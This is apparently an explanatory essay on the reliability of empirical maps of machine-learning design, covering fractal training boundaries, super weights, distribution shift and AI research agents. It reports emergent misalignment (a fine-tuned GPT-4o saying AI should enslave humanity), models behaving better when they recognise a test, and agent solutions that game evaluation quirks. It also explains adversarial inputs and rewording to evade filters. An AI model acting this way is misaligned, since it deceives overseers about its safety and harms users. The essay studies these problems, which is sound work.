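When the learning rate is too high, training can diverge, meaning the loss grows without limit instead of falling. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, charted where this happens in a network with 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units, and only 272 weights. He varied the learning rates of its two layers separately and kept everything else the same, including the starting weights and the data. Each chart covered 4,096 values of each rate, or about 17 million training runs, most of them 500 steps long.

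He then zoomed in on the boundary between stable and divergent training, doubling the magnification about 50 times. The boundary was fractal over a range of scales of more than ten billion to one. He found this in all six versions of the experiment, including ones with different activation functions, one with a single training example, and one that plotted the average starting weight on one axis. The boundary was fractal even when he trained on small random batches of data, although he had thought the randomness might blur the fine detail. The estimated fractal dimensions ranged from 1.17 to 1.98.

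Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand where to zoom in, so his charts may favour the most intricate parts of the boundary. Some parts of the boundary are not fractal. For example, when the first layer's learning rate is tiny, only the output layer learns, and training becomes a linear regression with a known solution.

*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) repeated the experiment on a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models. It had 95,973 weights and learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. Torkamandi varied two learning rates, one for the attention layers and one for everything else, and found a stable region surrounded by a jagged border. In the areas he magnified, the border's dimension was between 1.54 and 1.98.

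However, he counted a run as successful only if its loss fell below a threshold and stopped fluctuating, so a run could fail without diverging. One failed model still wrote mostly real words, repeating ones such as "the" and "that". Part of this border therefore separates good training from mediocre training. The network was also far smaller than any commercial language model, so the border may be different for a large one.

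Fractal boundaries don't require a complicated network. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, began with a single weight x and the loss x². Each training step subtracts the learning rate s times the slope, 2x, which multiplies x by 1 − 2s. Training therefore converges if s is between 0 and 1 and diverges if s is above 1. Liu then added ripples to the loss:

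x² + ε cos(2πx/λ)

Here ε is the height of the ripples and λ is their length. The boundary became fractal when ε/λ² rose above about 0.05, which is also where the curve starts to bend downwards in places. On such a curve, a slightly different learning rate can take x to a point where the slope is very different, and later steps magnify the difference. With ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the boundary had a dimension of 0.996, close to the maximum of 1 for a single learning rate.

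The loss surfaces of real networks also bend downwards in places, which may explain Sohl-Dickstein's result. But Liu points out that a fractal boundary confined to a very narrow range of learning rates would rarely matter in practice. The fractal dimension measures how intricate the boundary is but not how wide a range it occupies, which an engineer also needs to know.

*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) studies a problem simple enough to solve exactly, in which training adjusts two numbers, u and v, to make their product equal a target. It derives a formula for the critical learning rate, below which training converges from almost any starting point. If u and v both start at 2 and the target is 1, the critical rate is 2/3. At exactly that rate, both numbers alternate between 2 and −2 at each step forever.

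Near the critical learning rate, tiny changes in the starting values can lead to very different solutions. When Liang and Montúfar added a penalty for large values, the boundary between starting values from which training converges and those from which it diverges also became fractal. Training was stable at lower learning rates.

### Smoother results near the best settings

Developers try to avoid settings that make training fail, so they care more about what happens near the best ones. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier, each with 1,024 random configurations. Close to the best settings, the average results formed a smooth quadratic bowl. This region included 44 per cent of the configurations for the language model, 57 per cent for the text classifier and 34 per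 cent for the image classifier.

They also retrained eight configurations of the image classifier 128 times each. The worst ones gave erratic results. For the better ones, the standard deviation of the error rate across runs was only about 0.12 percentage points and hardly differed between configurations.

The bowl and the fractal boundary can both exist because they lie in different parts of the design space. They may be close together, though, since Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best hyperparameters are typically near the edge of instability. Lourie and colleagues also inferred the bowl from the overall spread of results. Their 1,024 samples were scattered too sparsely over five to eight hyperparameters to rule out an isolated jump between two configurations.

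A smooth average can also hide changes in individual answers. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, trained pairs of networks with identical settings and almost identical starting weights. In their main example, the networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from data with half the labels corrupted. Paired networks gave different answers to about 2.9 per cent of inputs, and bringing their starting weights closer did not reduce this. Even when the starting weights differed by the smallest amount the computer could store, about 48 per cent of pairs ended training in different states, with different units in the last hidden layer switched off.

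Ly and Gong propose that the starting points leading to different outcomes are completely intermingled, so every starting point has neighbours that lead to a different outcome. They showed that a network with four weights meets the known conditions for this. In that network, two sets of starting weights had to be almost 10,000 times closer together to halve the chance that they led to different outcomes. For larger networks, Ly and Gong offer this only as a possible explanation.

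The corrupted labels may have increased the disagreement, but Ly and Gong found the same pattern without them and in several other kinds of network. Lower learning rates made the results reproducible but worsened training performance. In most of the set-ups they tested, results were not reproducible at the best learning rate.

A disagreement of 2.9 per cent means 290 changed answers on 10,000 inputs, though the overall error rate could be the same. If an engineer tests one network and then releases a retrained copy, the results may not hold for the copy's individual answers, even though the design is unchanged. Testing many copies would show how much they vary, but each released copy would still need its own tests.

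### Removing a single weight

A designer who edits the weights directly can cause much larger jumps. Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that some language models have a few "super weights", and that setting just one of them to zero can ruin the model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models, using the positions that Yu's team had identified. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, and scores on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice questions on which guessing scores about 25 per cent:

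| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

Mistral-7B has about seven billion weights, and removing one of them reduced it to guessing.

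In five other models, including newer versions of Llama, removing two weights had almost no effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the large effect is not universal. But they chose the largest weights in these models, whereas Yu's team had looked for weights that produce sudden spikes in a network's activations. This shows that a large weight need not be critical, but the five models may still have critical weights that nobody has found.

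Training only the critical weights also did damage. When the researchers trained the 4,096 highest-ranked weights in OLMo-1B, its ARC-Easy score fell from 60.7 to 26.3 per cent. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised the score from 60.7 to 64.2 per cent, although they ran this comparison only once. Two edits that change the same number of weights can therefore have opposite effects, which is a problem for any rule that limits modifications by counting changed weights.

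### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers more often change weights by fine-tuning, and the effects may spread surprisingly far. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that models they fine-tuned to write computer code with security flaws also began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They call this *emergent misalignment*.

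OpenAI's GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before fine-tuning but did so more than 80 per cent of the time afterwards, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2026). On a set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned version gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity, and it gave harmful or violent advice in response to other questions. Because the researchers selected the questions, the 20 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often the model would give misaligned answers in ordinary use.

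Betley's team reported the result in a February 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a fuller version in January 2026. According to the preprint's abstract, quoted by Willison (2025), the effect appeared in a range of models and was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

According to a referee's summary in the journal's *Peer Review File*, the effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had deliberately asked for insecure code, so the flawed code alone cannot explain it. Engineers who mapped the effects of fine-tuning using only the subject and amount of training data could have missed the cause, because they would have left out whether the user had asked for the flaws.

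In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on narrow sets of bad examples, including insecure code and risky financial advice, and used other language models to score the answers to unrelated questions. In most cases, misalignment increased steadily as the loss on the narrow training data fell. The researchers also varied how the learning rate changed during training on financial advice, looking for a schedule that taught the narrow task equally well with less misalignment elsewhere, but found none.

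The damage was uneven across questions. Zhang and colleagues recorded each model's internal activations on the test questions before fine-tuning, and used them to predict how well it would answer each question afterwards. These predictions explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores, so an engineer could make a rough guess in advance about which questions were most at risk.

### Inputs chosen to cause mistakes

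An *adversarial input* is one that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make a system fail. A simple image classifier shows why small alterations can be effective. Suppose it multiplies each of the n numbers in an image by a weight, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. If the weights are about 1/√n in size and the image numbers are about 1 in size, with random signs, the total is typically about 1 or −1.

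A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Changing each of them by 0.01 in a random direction shifts the total by only about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker can instead choose the direction of each change to match the sign of its weight, so that every change pushes the total the same way. The shift is then

0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9

which is enough to reverse almost every answer. The attacker's changes are no larger than the random ones, but their effect is 388 times as great. Real networks are not linear, but many of them are close to linear over very small changes, so the same reasoning often applies. Someone who has the weights can calculate the best direction for each change. Someone who doesn't can try different changes and keep those that move the answer the right way.

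This classifier could be right about every unaltered image and wrong about nearly every altered one. Researchers distinguish the average error, which is the mean of e(x) over ordinary inputs x, from the *robust error*:

mean over x of [ max e(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ ]

Here e(x) is 1 if the system makes a mistake on x and 0 if it doesn't. Testers can estimate the average error by drawing ordinary inputs at random, but this leaves the maximum inside the brackets almost unexamined. Adding random noise doesn't help much, given the 388-fold difference. Even a deliberate attack gives only a lower limit on the robust error, because a better attack might find mistakes that the first one missed.

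Language models take words instead of pixels, so an attacker might rephrase a forbidden request or add text that changes how the model responds. Text has no obvious equivalent of changing every pixel value by 0.01. Someone has to decide which rewordings count as small, and an attacker has no reason to use only those.

A low average error on ordinary inputs also doesn't limit how many failures someone can cause by looking for them. Suppose a model fails on one in a million ordinary inputs. If 1,000 users send 100 inputs each, they will cause 0.1 failures on average. But an attacker who finds one failing input and sends it 100 times will cause 100 failures, if the model responds the same way each time.

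### Can engineers map the sensitive places?

A defender of empirical maps can reply that large effects are usually easy to see with the right measurement. A diverging training run has a very high loss. Removing a super weight multiplies perplexity hundreds or thousands of times. Emergent misalignment mostly grows with training, so developers who ask a model questions unrelated to its fine-tuning task during training could notice it and stop before it gets worse. Betley's team discovered the effect by testing, without a theory that predicted it.

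Engineers can also map sensitive places to avoid them. They don't need to map a fractal boundary in full detail if they can choose a learning rate well below it. Subramanian and colleagues used 1,000 passages of text to search OLMo-1B for weights that cause activation spikes. The same nine positions produced the largest spikes in every passage, and the full list of positions stopped changing after about 100 passages. The search took minutes on a single graphics processor.

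They also fine-tuned the model with *LoRA*, a common method that makes small coordinated changes across whole layers instead of changing selected weights independently. Applying it to the attention layers left the super weights untouched and raised OLMo-1B's ARC-Easy score to 66.9 per cent. A designer can therefore improve the model without changing its most fragile weights.

This defence works best for training settings, where the main danger is a failed run that developers can discard. Even there, avoiding the sensitive region may reduce performance, as it did in Ly and Gong's experiments. A designer whose only goal is a low loss will tend to choose settings near the edge.

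The defence is weaker for weights and training data because engineers have to know what to measure. The search for activation spikes worked because Yu's team had already linked them to critical weights. The choice of test matters too. Removing two weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity more than 4,000-fold but lowered its ARC-Easy score only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. An engineer who ran only ARC-Easy would have seen a moderate decline, even though the model could no longer predict ordinary text.

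Developers may not suspect that they need to test for emergent misalignment. Someone who trains a model to write insecure code has reason to expect trouble. But Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. A developer who saw nothing wrong with those answers might have tested only the model's chemistry.

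Betley and colleagues call for a "mature science of alignment" that can predict when and why a change to a model might cause misaligned behaviour. According to Nature Asia's English summary, it is still unclear how the bad behaviour spreads from one task to another. Until someone can explain this, developers have to guess which unrelated questions to test, and a model that passes may still fail on a question they didn't think of.

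Even a good map of a system's sensitive places may not be enough to deal with adversarial inputs. Engineers can avoid using a dangerous learning rate or editing a critical weight, but they can't stop an attacker from trying inputs that cause failures. They can train the model on known failures or block similar inputs, but either step changes the system, and attackers can then search the new version for failures.

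## Does a map still hold when the conditions of use change?

A system's inputs can change even when nobody is attacking it. A developer may test a model on exam questions and then sell it to hospitals, or users may start asking about new subjects. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which engineers tested a system and those in which people use it. It can make a map misleading even if every test result in the map was correct.

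### One system, two error rates

Suppose engineers test two models on a set of questions, 90 per cent of them easy and 10 per cent hard. In use, only 40 per cent of the questions are easy.

| Model | Errors on easy questions | Errors on hard questions | Errors on the test | Errors in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 12.4% |
| B | 3% | 8% | 3.5% | 6.0% |

Model A's error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% on the test and 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.4% in use, although the model has not changed. Engineers who trusted the test would choose A, and users would get about twice as many wrong answers as from B.

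Engineers who know the mix of questions in use can correct the estimate without testing again. *Reweighting* multiplies each test result by

w = share in use / share in the test

which is 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for easy questions and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for hard ones. If model A got 9 of 900 easy questions and 20 of 100 hard ones wrong, its weighted errors are 9 × 0.44 + 20 × 6 = 124 in 1,000, or 12.4 per cent. Weighting by this ratio gives an estimate that is right on average, as *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains. The method assumes that only the mix of inputs changes, while the outcomes for any given input stay the same. *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (2019) sets out this assumption. In the example, the hard questions in use must be no harder than those in the test.

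Reweighting becomes unreliable when the test contains few cases of a kind that is common in use. With only five hard questions in 1,000, each has a weight of 120, so one wrong answer adds 12 percentage points to the estimated error rate. Model A has about a one-in-three chance of getting all five right, in which case the estimate would be about 0.4 per cent. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a handful of cases, or even one, can dominate a reweighted result.

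If the test contains no hard questions, calculating the weight for hard questions would require dividing by zero. Suppose one question in ten is in a language that nobody tested. The model might get all of those right or all of them wrong, so its overall error rate is uncertain by 10 percentage points, however many more questions the engineers ask in the languages already tested. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu et al., 2023) describes the same limit for training data. Reweighting is enough when the data cover all the conditions of use. Otherwise, the paper's method reweights the part that the data cover and needs new examples from the rest.

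A language model's inputs don't come sorted into "easy" and "hard". Someone has to decide which differences between inputs matter before calculating any weights.

### Models that tie on the test

Even two copies of the same design can respond differently when the conditions of use change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted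 images such as these.

D'Amour and colleagues show how this can happen with a simple model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which infected people infect others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, the number of infections grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so early case counts fit both pairs of values equally well. But under the first pair, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the epidemic's peak, compared with about 4.5 per cent under the second. When a computer fits the model to early data, the pair it returns depends on arbitrary choices, such as the starting guess.

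D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in practical systems. The performance of ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on photographs from familiar cameras. They also trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions did about equally well, but the correlation between a version's gender associations for different jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

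The image classifier's accuracy varied little on photographs of objects in unusual settings, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. A larger model, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, was more accurate on every test, but its accuracy still varied by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

Engineers don't usually treat the seed as a design parameter, so all 50 classifiers occupy the same point on the map. Ly and Gong found that retrained copies can disagree on individual answers. D'Amour's results show that their average performance can also differ when conditions change. Engineers would have to measure this variation separately for each new condition.

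Later research has looked at whether the problem shrinks as models grow. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 more language models for studying the effects of seeds, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word predictions of models with different seeds. The models agreed at first and then diverged, and only the larger ones slowly converged again. This suggests that size helps, but models that agree about the next word may still perform differently under a shift.

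Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether success under one shift predicts success under another. They fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on other collections of sentences. Guessing scores 50 per cent. Two of the models trained on a collection called SNLI had these average scores:

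| Model | SNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion weights | 96.1% | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2, 32 billion weights | 98.0% | 60.7% | 69.6% |

OPT did 16 points better than OLMo2 on SciTail but 20 points worse on PAWS, where it was no better than guessing. Boglioni and colleagues also followed each model through fine-tuning and removed the part of its scores that its performance on the familiar test could explain. The remaining variation was positively correlated for some pairs of tests and negatively for others, and the sign for the same pair could differ between models. They studied only one kind of task, but an engineer should not assume that a model that copes with one shift will cope with the next.

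Engineers can do better if they can measure the shift. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes tests in which the link between the source of the data and the correct answer changed. Accuracy for the worst-served group under familiar conditions did not strongly predict its accuracy after the change, though the five seeds tested are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. But accuracy fell almost linearly as the shift grew, so the size of the shift could serve as a coordinate on the map.

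### Accuracy on the line

Changing the conditions often affects different models in a very regular way. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on shifted data. They converted each accuracy into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent became 0, 84 per cent became 1 and 97.7 per cent became 2. On this scale, the results often fell almost exactly on a straight line:

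| Shift | Models | Variation explained by the line |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a small-image collection (CIFAR-10) | 1,060 | 99.7% |
| New version of ImageNet | 219 | 99.6% |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 98.4% |

Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it. An engineer could therefore test some models under both conditions, fit the line, and predict how other models will do from the standard test alone, without knowing why the line holds. If the line had a slope of 0.7 and passed through zero, a model with 84 per cent accuracy on familiar data would score about 76 per cent on shifted data, and one with 97.7 per cent would score about 92 per cent.

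This is the best evidence that a theory-free map can survive a change of conditions, and it is partly compatible with D'Amour's results. A line drawn through models of very different quality can predict that a model with 90 per cent accuracy will beat one with 70 per cent, but it may not help in choosing among 50 copies that all score about 76 per cent.

Miller and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on a simple classifier that responds to a single direction in a space of d dimensions. Suppose a shift moves all the data in a random direction. When d is large, that direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the classifier's, so the move barely affects the classifier's output. The shift may also change how far apart the classes are and how spread out each one is, but this affects all such classifiers in the same proportion, which produces the line. Departures from the line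 shrink in proportion to 1/√d. The argument fails if someone who knows the classifier chooses the direction, as an attacker would.

Language models show a similar regularity. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 saved versions of language models to compare losses on different collections of text and sets of questions. The loss on one collection predicted the loss on another through the formula

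L₂ = K(L₁ − E₁)ᵏ + E₂

where L₁ and L₂ are the two losses, E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that the models could reach, and K and k are fitted constants. Changing the size of the model, the training algorithm or even the architecture hardly moved the curve. Changing the training data moved it a lot, the same condition that limits forecasts of capability. The formula also predicts loss better than success. One type of model followed the curve on a set of science questions without ever answering them better than chance.

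### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. In one experiment, they trained models to detect breast cancer in tissue samples from several hospitals, then tested them on samples from a new hospital with different staining and imaging. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy at the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the variation.

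Random noise also weakened the pattern in small images, where the line explained only 44 per cent of the variation. When the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, as their theory had suggested, the line explained 93 per cent. The theory therefore helped them identify a condition under which the line holds.

Under some shifts, the models that do best on the familiar test do worst elsewhere. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this in several real datasets. One possible cause is a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the test but not everywhere. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnosed skin cancer partly from ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Relying on the ink would improve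 its score on those photographs but would not help with patients no doctor had examined. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that errors in the data, combined with irrelevant features, can also make accuracy elsewhere fall as accuracy on the familiar test rises.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that a positive correlation between accuracy on familiar and new data can reverse within a subset of the new data. They trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from another hospital system. Across all the new X-rays, accuracy on familiar and new images had a correlation of 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 (77 per cent), the correlation was −0.60.

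An average can rise even when accuracy falls on most cases. If accuracy drops from 70 to 69 per cent on 77 per cent of the images and rises from 60 to 80 per cent on the rest, overall accuracy increases from 67.7 to 71.5 per cent. An engineer who saw only the average would approve a change that made the system worse for most patients.

Salaudeen's team used an algorithm to search for the subset with the lowest correlation, so it is not a typical sample. But they checked the result on models not used in the search, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. The affected subset varied widely in size, and in one collection of drawings and photographs it was only about 6 per cent of the test images. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes the broader criticism that popular benchmarks show the line because they leave out harmful changes in spurious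 correlations.

The line is therefore a useful pattern to check for, but engineers can't assume it exists. They need some results from the new conditions to know whether it does and where it lies, and they need to look at more than the average.

### Knowing what differs between two settings

Engineers who modify a system also need to know whether a change will have the same effect in a new setting. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can validly apply an experimental result to a setting where they can observe but not experiment.

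To put numbers on one of their examples, suppose a trial in Los Angeles finds that a treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points for younger people and 30 points for older ones. If 30 per cent of the city's people are older, the average effect is 16 points. If 60 per cent of New Yorkers are older, and the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, the effect in New York is

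0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 points

This is reweighting again, and it works because the researchers know people's ages. Suppose they had recorded only language skills, which tend to increase with age but have no effect on the treatment or on recovery. In Los Angeles, 60 per cent of older people and 20 per cent of younger people have strong skills, which makes 32 per cent overall, compared with 44 per cent in New York. The effect in New York could be 22 points if New Yorkers are older, but it is still 16 if they are the same age as people in Los Angeles and learn languages earlier. Reweighting by language skill gives about 17 points, which is wrong in both cases.

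The researchers need to know why the two cities differ before they can apply the Los Angeles result to New York. A larger trial in Los Angeles or a more accurate survey of language skills in New York would not provide that knowledge. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that carrying over a result "requires knowledge of the mechanisms, or processes, through which population differences come about".

They represent this knowledge in a diagram of causes and mark each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that its mechanism is the same in both. A set of rules then determines whether the result carries over and which data the calculation needs. If every variable is marked, the experiment in Los Angeles is no help in New York.

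The diagram is much less than a full theory, because it shows what affects what but includes no formulas. Engineers need it only when they can't repeat the experiment in the new setting, perhaps because a test there would be dangerous or because people will use the system in more settings than anyone can test.

### When people respond to the change

Repeating old tests won't help if the modification changes the conditions. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about government policy in 1976. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might try to create jobs by letting prices rise faster. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they set wages and prices to match, and the extra jobs may disappear. The *Lucas critique* is that a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the change.

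In the notation of the first section, the conditions c depend on the design d. An engineer who changes d to d′ and reads the result from a map gets f(d′, c(d)), the outcome if everyone behaves as before. The actual outcome is f(d′, c(d′)). Suppose a new filter blocks 900 of 1,000 harmful requests collected before its release. Half of the people making such requests then learn to reword them, and the filter catches only 10 per cent of the reworded ones. It now blocks 450 of the unchanged requests and 50 of the reworded ones, or 500 in total. The original test was accurate only for requests from people who had never encountered the filter.

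Pearl and Bareinboim give a medical example. If researchers announce that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug companies will rush to sell products that lower it. Cholesterol levels in the population then change, and an older drug's effect on cholesterol may change too. The researchers can still combine part of the original trial with new observations of people's cholesterol, but only if they assume that the rest of the causal diagram has stayed the same.

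Developers can measure some of people's response to a change by releasing it to a few users first. But people may take months to adapt, and they have less reason to while the change affects only a few users.

### When a model recognises a test

AI systems can also respond to their conditions, including being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In one experimental training run that OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research studied in September 2025, evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent.

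Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of certain requests, but gives none when it recognises a test. Suppose also that it never mistakes ordinary use for a test. If it recognises 2 per cent of tests, engineers will measure a harmful-answer rate of 9.8 per cent. If training raises recognition to 20.6 per cent, they will measure 7.9 per cent. The model would seem safer, but users would get as many harmful answers as before. If the model recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero, and reweighting the results could not correct it because none would show how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test.

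Researchers are still working out how to measure evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark for the most advanced models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines what six open-weight models represent internally, what they put into words and what affects their behaviour. It concludes that no single measure captures evaluation awareness, so counting how often a model mentions a test may not be enough. It also cites 2026 papers that disagree about the effect on behaviour, including *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*.

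## Do AI designers leave the regions that humans have explored?

Even a map made under the right conditions is little help with a design that is far from any that has been tested. Engineers usually make small changes to a design they know, which keeps them near earlier results. An AI designer might go further from those results in three ways.

An AI designer could add a component that nobody has used, such as a new kind of layer. The map has no axis for this component because every earlier test left it out. The designer could also combine known components in an untested way, in which case the map has all the axes but no result at that point. Or it could abandon the old list of design parameters, for instance by writing a network's code freely instead of choosing a width and a depth. Earlier results may then have no clear position in the new design space, so an engineer can't tell how far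 a new design is from a tested one.

### A billion combinations of 30 techniques

An AI designer can easily go beyond the tested designs by combining known techniques in new ways. Suppose developers know 30 techniques for training a language model and can use or omit each one. That gives 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible designs. At five minutes per test, one machine would need about 10,000 years to try them all. If developers had tested a million of them, a design picked at random would have less than a one in a thousand chance of being among those tested.

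This count leaves out the settings of each technique and the order in which developers apply them. If order matters, there are 24,360 ways to apply three of the 30. Every combination of on/off techniques is a corner of the cube, so an untested combination always lies outside the convex hull of the tested ones.

### Evidence that AI designers use known methods

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven AI models 36 long tasks, such as training a network or speeding up code for graphics processors. Each model tried each task three times, and the researchers kept the best attempt, which gave 252 solutions. They had Claude Opus 4.8 sort these into eight categories. The largest category, with 111 solutions, contained combinations of established techniques. Another 16 solutions exploited a quirk of the evaluation and only three were novel, so a solution that departed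 from standard practice was more likely to game the test than to contain a new method.

None of the three novel solutions introduced a new component. One predicted the next frame of a video from estimates of how the picture was moving, a familiar technique in an unusual place. The three came from GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code and LongCat-2.0, not from the two highest-scoring models. Because the researchers looked only at the best attempts, they would have missed any stranger designs that scored lower. Only seven of the 36 tasks involved developing an AI model.

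Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, recorded every attempt their agents made to improve three training programs. The agents submitted 1,197 changes, 157 of them from agents working on the network's architecture, and improved all three programs. In one, an agent switched to a faster way of computing attention, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text. The researchers conclude that the agents combined and transferred known techniques, but proposed nothing as structurally new as the original transformer. Hardly any human research would meet that standard either.

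Agents showed a similar pattern on scientific problems. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 20 benchmarks from fields such as chemistry and astronomy. At least one agent beat the best published result on every benchmark, but almost all the gains came from routine engineering, such as tuning learning rates or making networks deeper. The agents tried varied ideas early on, then made small adjustments to whatever had worked.

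*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this narrowing. In its experiments, a language model repeatedly edited a training program or a prompt, ran it, and kept the edit if the score improved. The edited lines of code stayed as varied as before, but the purposes of the edits became much more alike. The researchers sorted the edits into nine kinds and calculated the entropy of the mix, a measure of its spread. On one task, entropy fell from 1.76 to 1.18 over 270 rounds, equivalent to going from 5.8 equally common kinds of edit to 3.3. Making the model's choices more random hardly reduced the narrowing.

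The largest study of ideas that nobody has built is *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026). AI agents wrote 219,655 research proposals in 12 scientific fields, each starting from five human papers. A model converted every text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The average distance from the starting papers was 0.322 for the proposals and 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the starting papers. The proposals were also more alike than human papers from the same area, although the agents had instructions to propose novel ideas. Part of the difference in distance may arise because a human paper can cite a starting paper in passing and be about something else.

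Most of these studies used models released before September 2026. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Four copies, each with eight graphics processors, worked as a team for 104 hours to turn a raw language model with four billion weights into a useful assistant. They raised its average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the official assistant built from a model of the same size and family.

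Every main step of the agents' recipe was a known method. They fine-tuned the model on examples, applied reinforcement learning (training on answers that a program had scored), averaged the weights of several versions, and fine-tuned the result on its own best answers. Within the first hour, all four agents were building on the same public collection of reasoning examples. They later tried alternatives but soon dropped them.

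One agent made a less standard change. During reinforcement learning, a model usually picks its words partly at random. The agent noticed that its model got stuck repeating itself when it always picked the most likely word, as most of the tests required. The agent had the model produce a quarter of its training answers that way, and this change and a new set of training problems together raised the score from 49.7 to 57.3.

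Athanor is one campaign with one model, and its starter code already included three of the four methods. It is some evidence that a newer model can do much better work without exploring more widely, but it doesn't establish this for newer models in general.

### Wider searches on request

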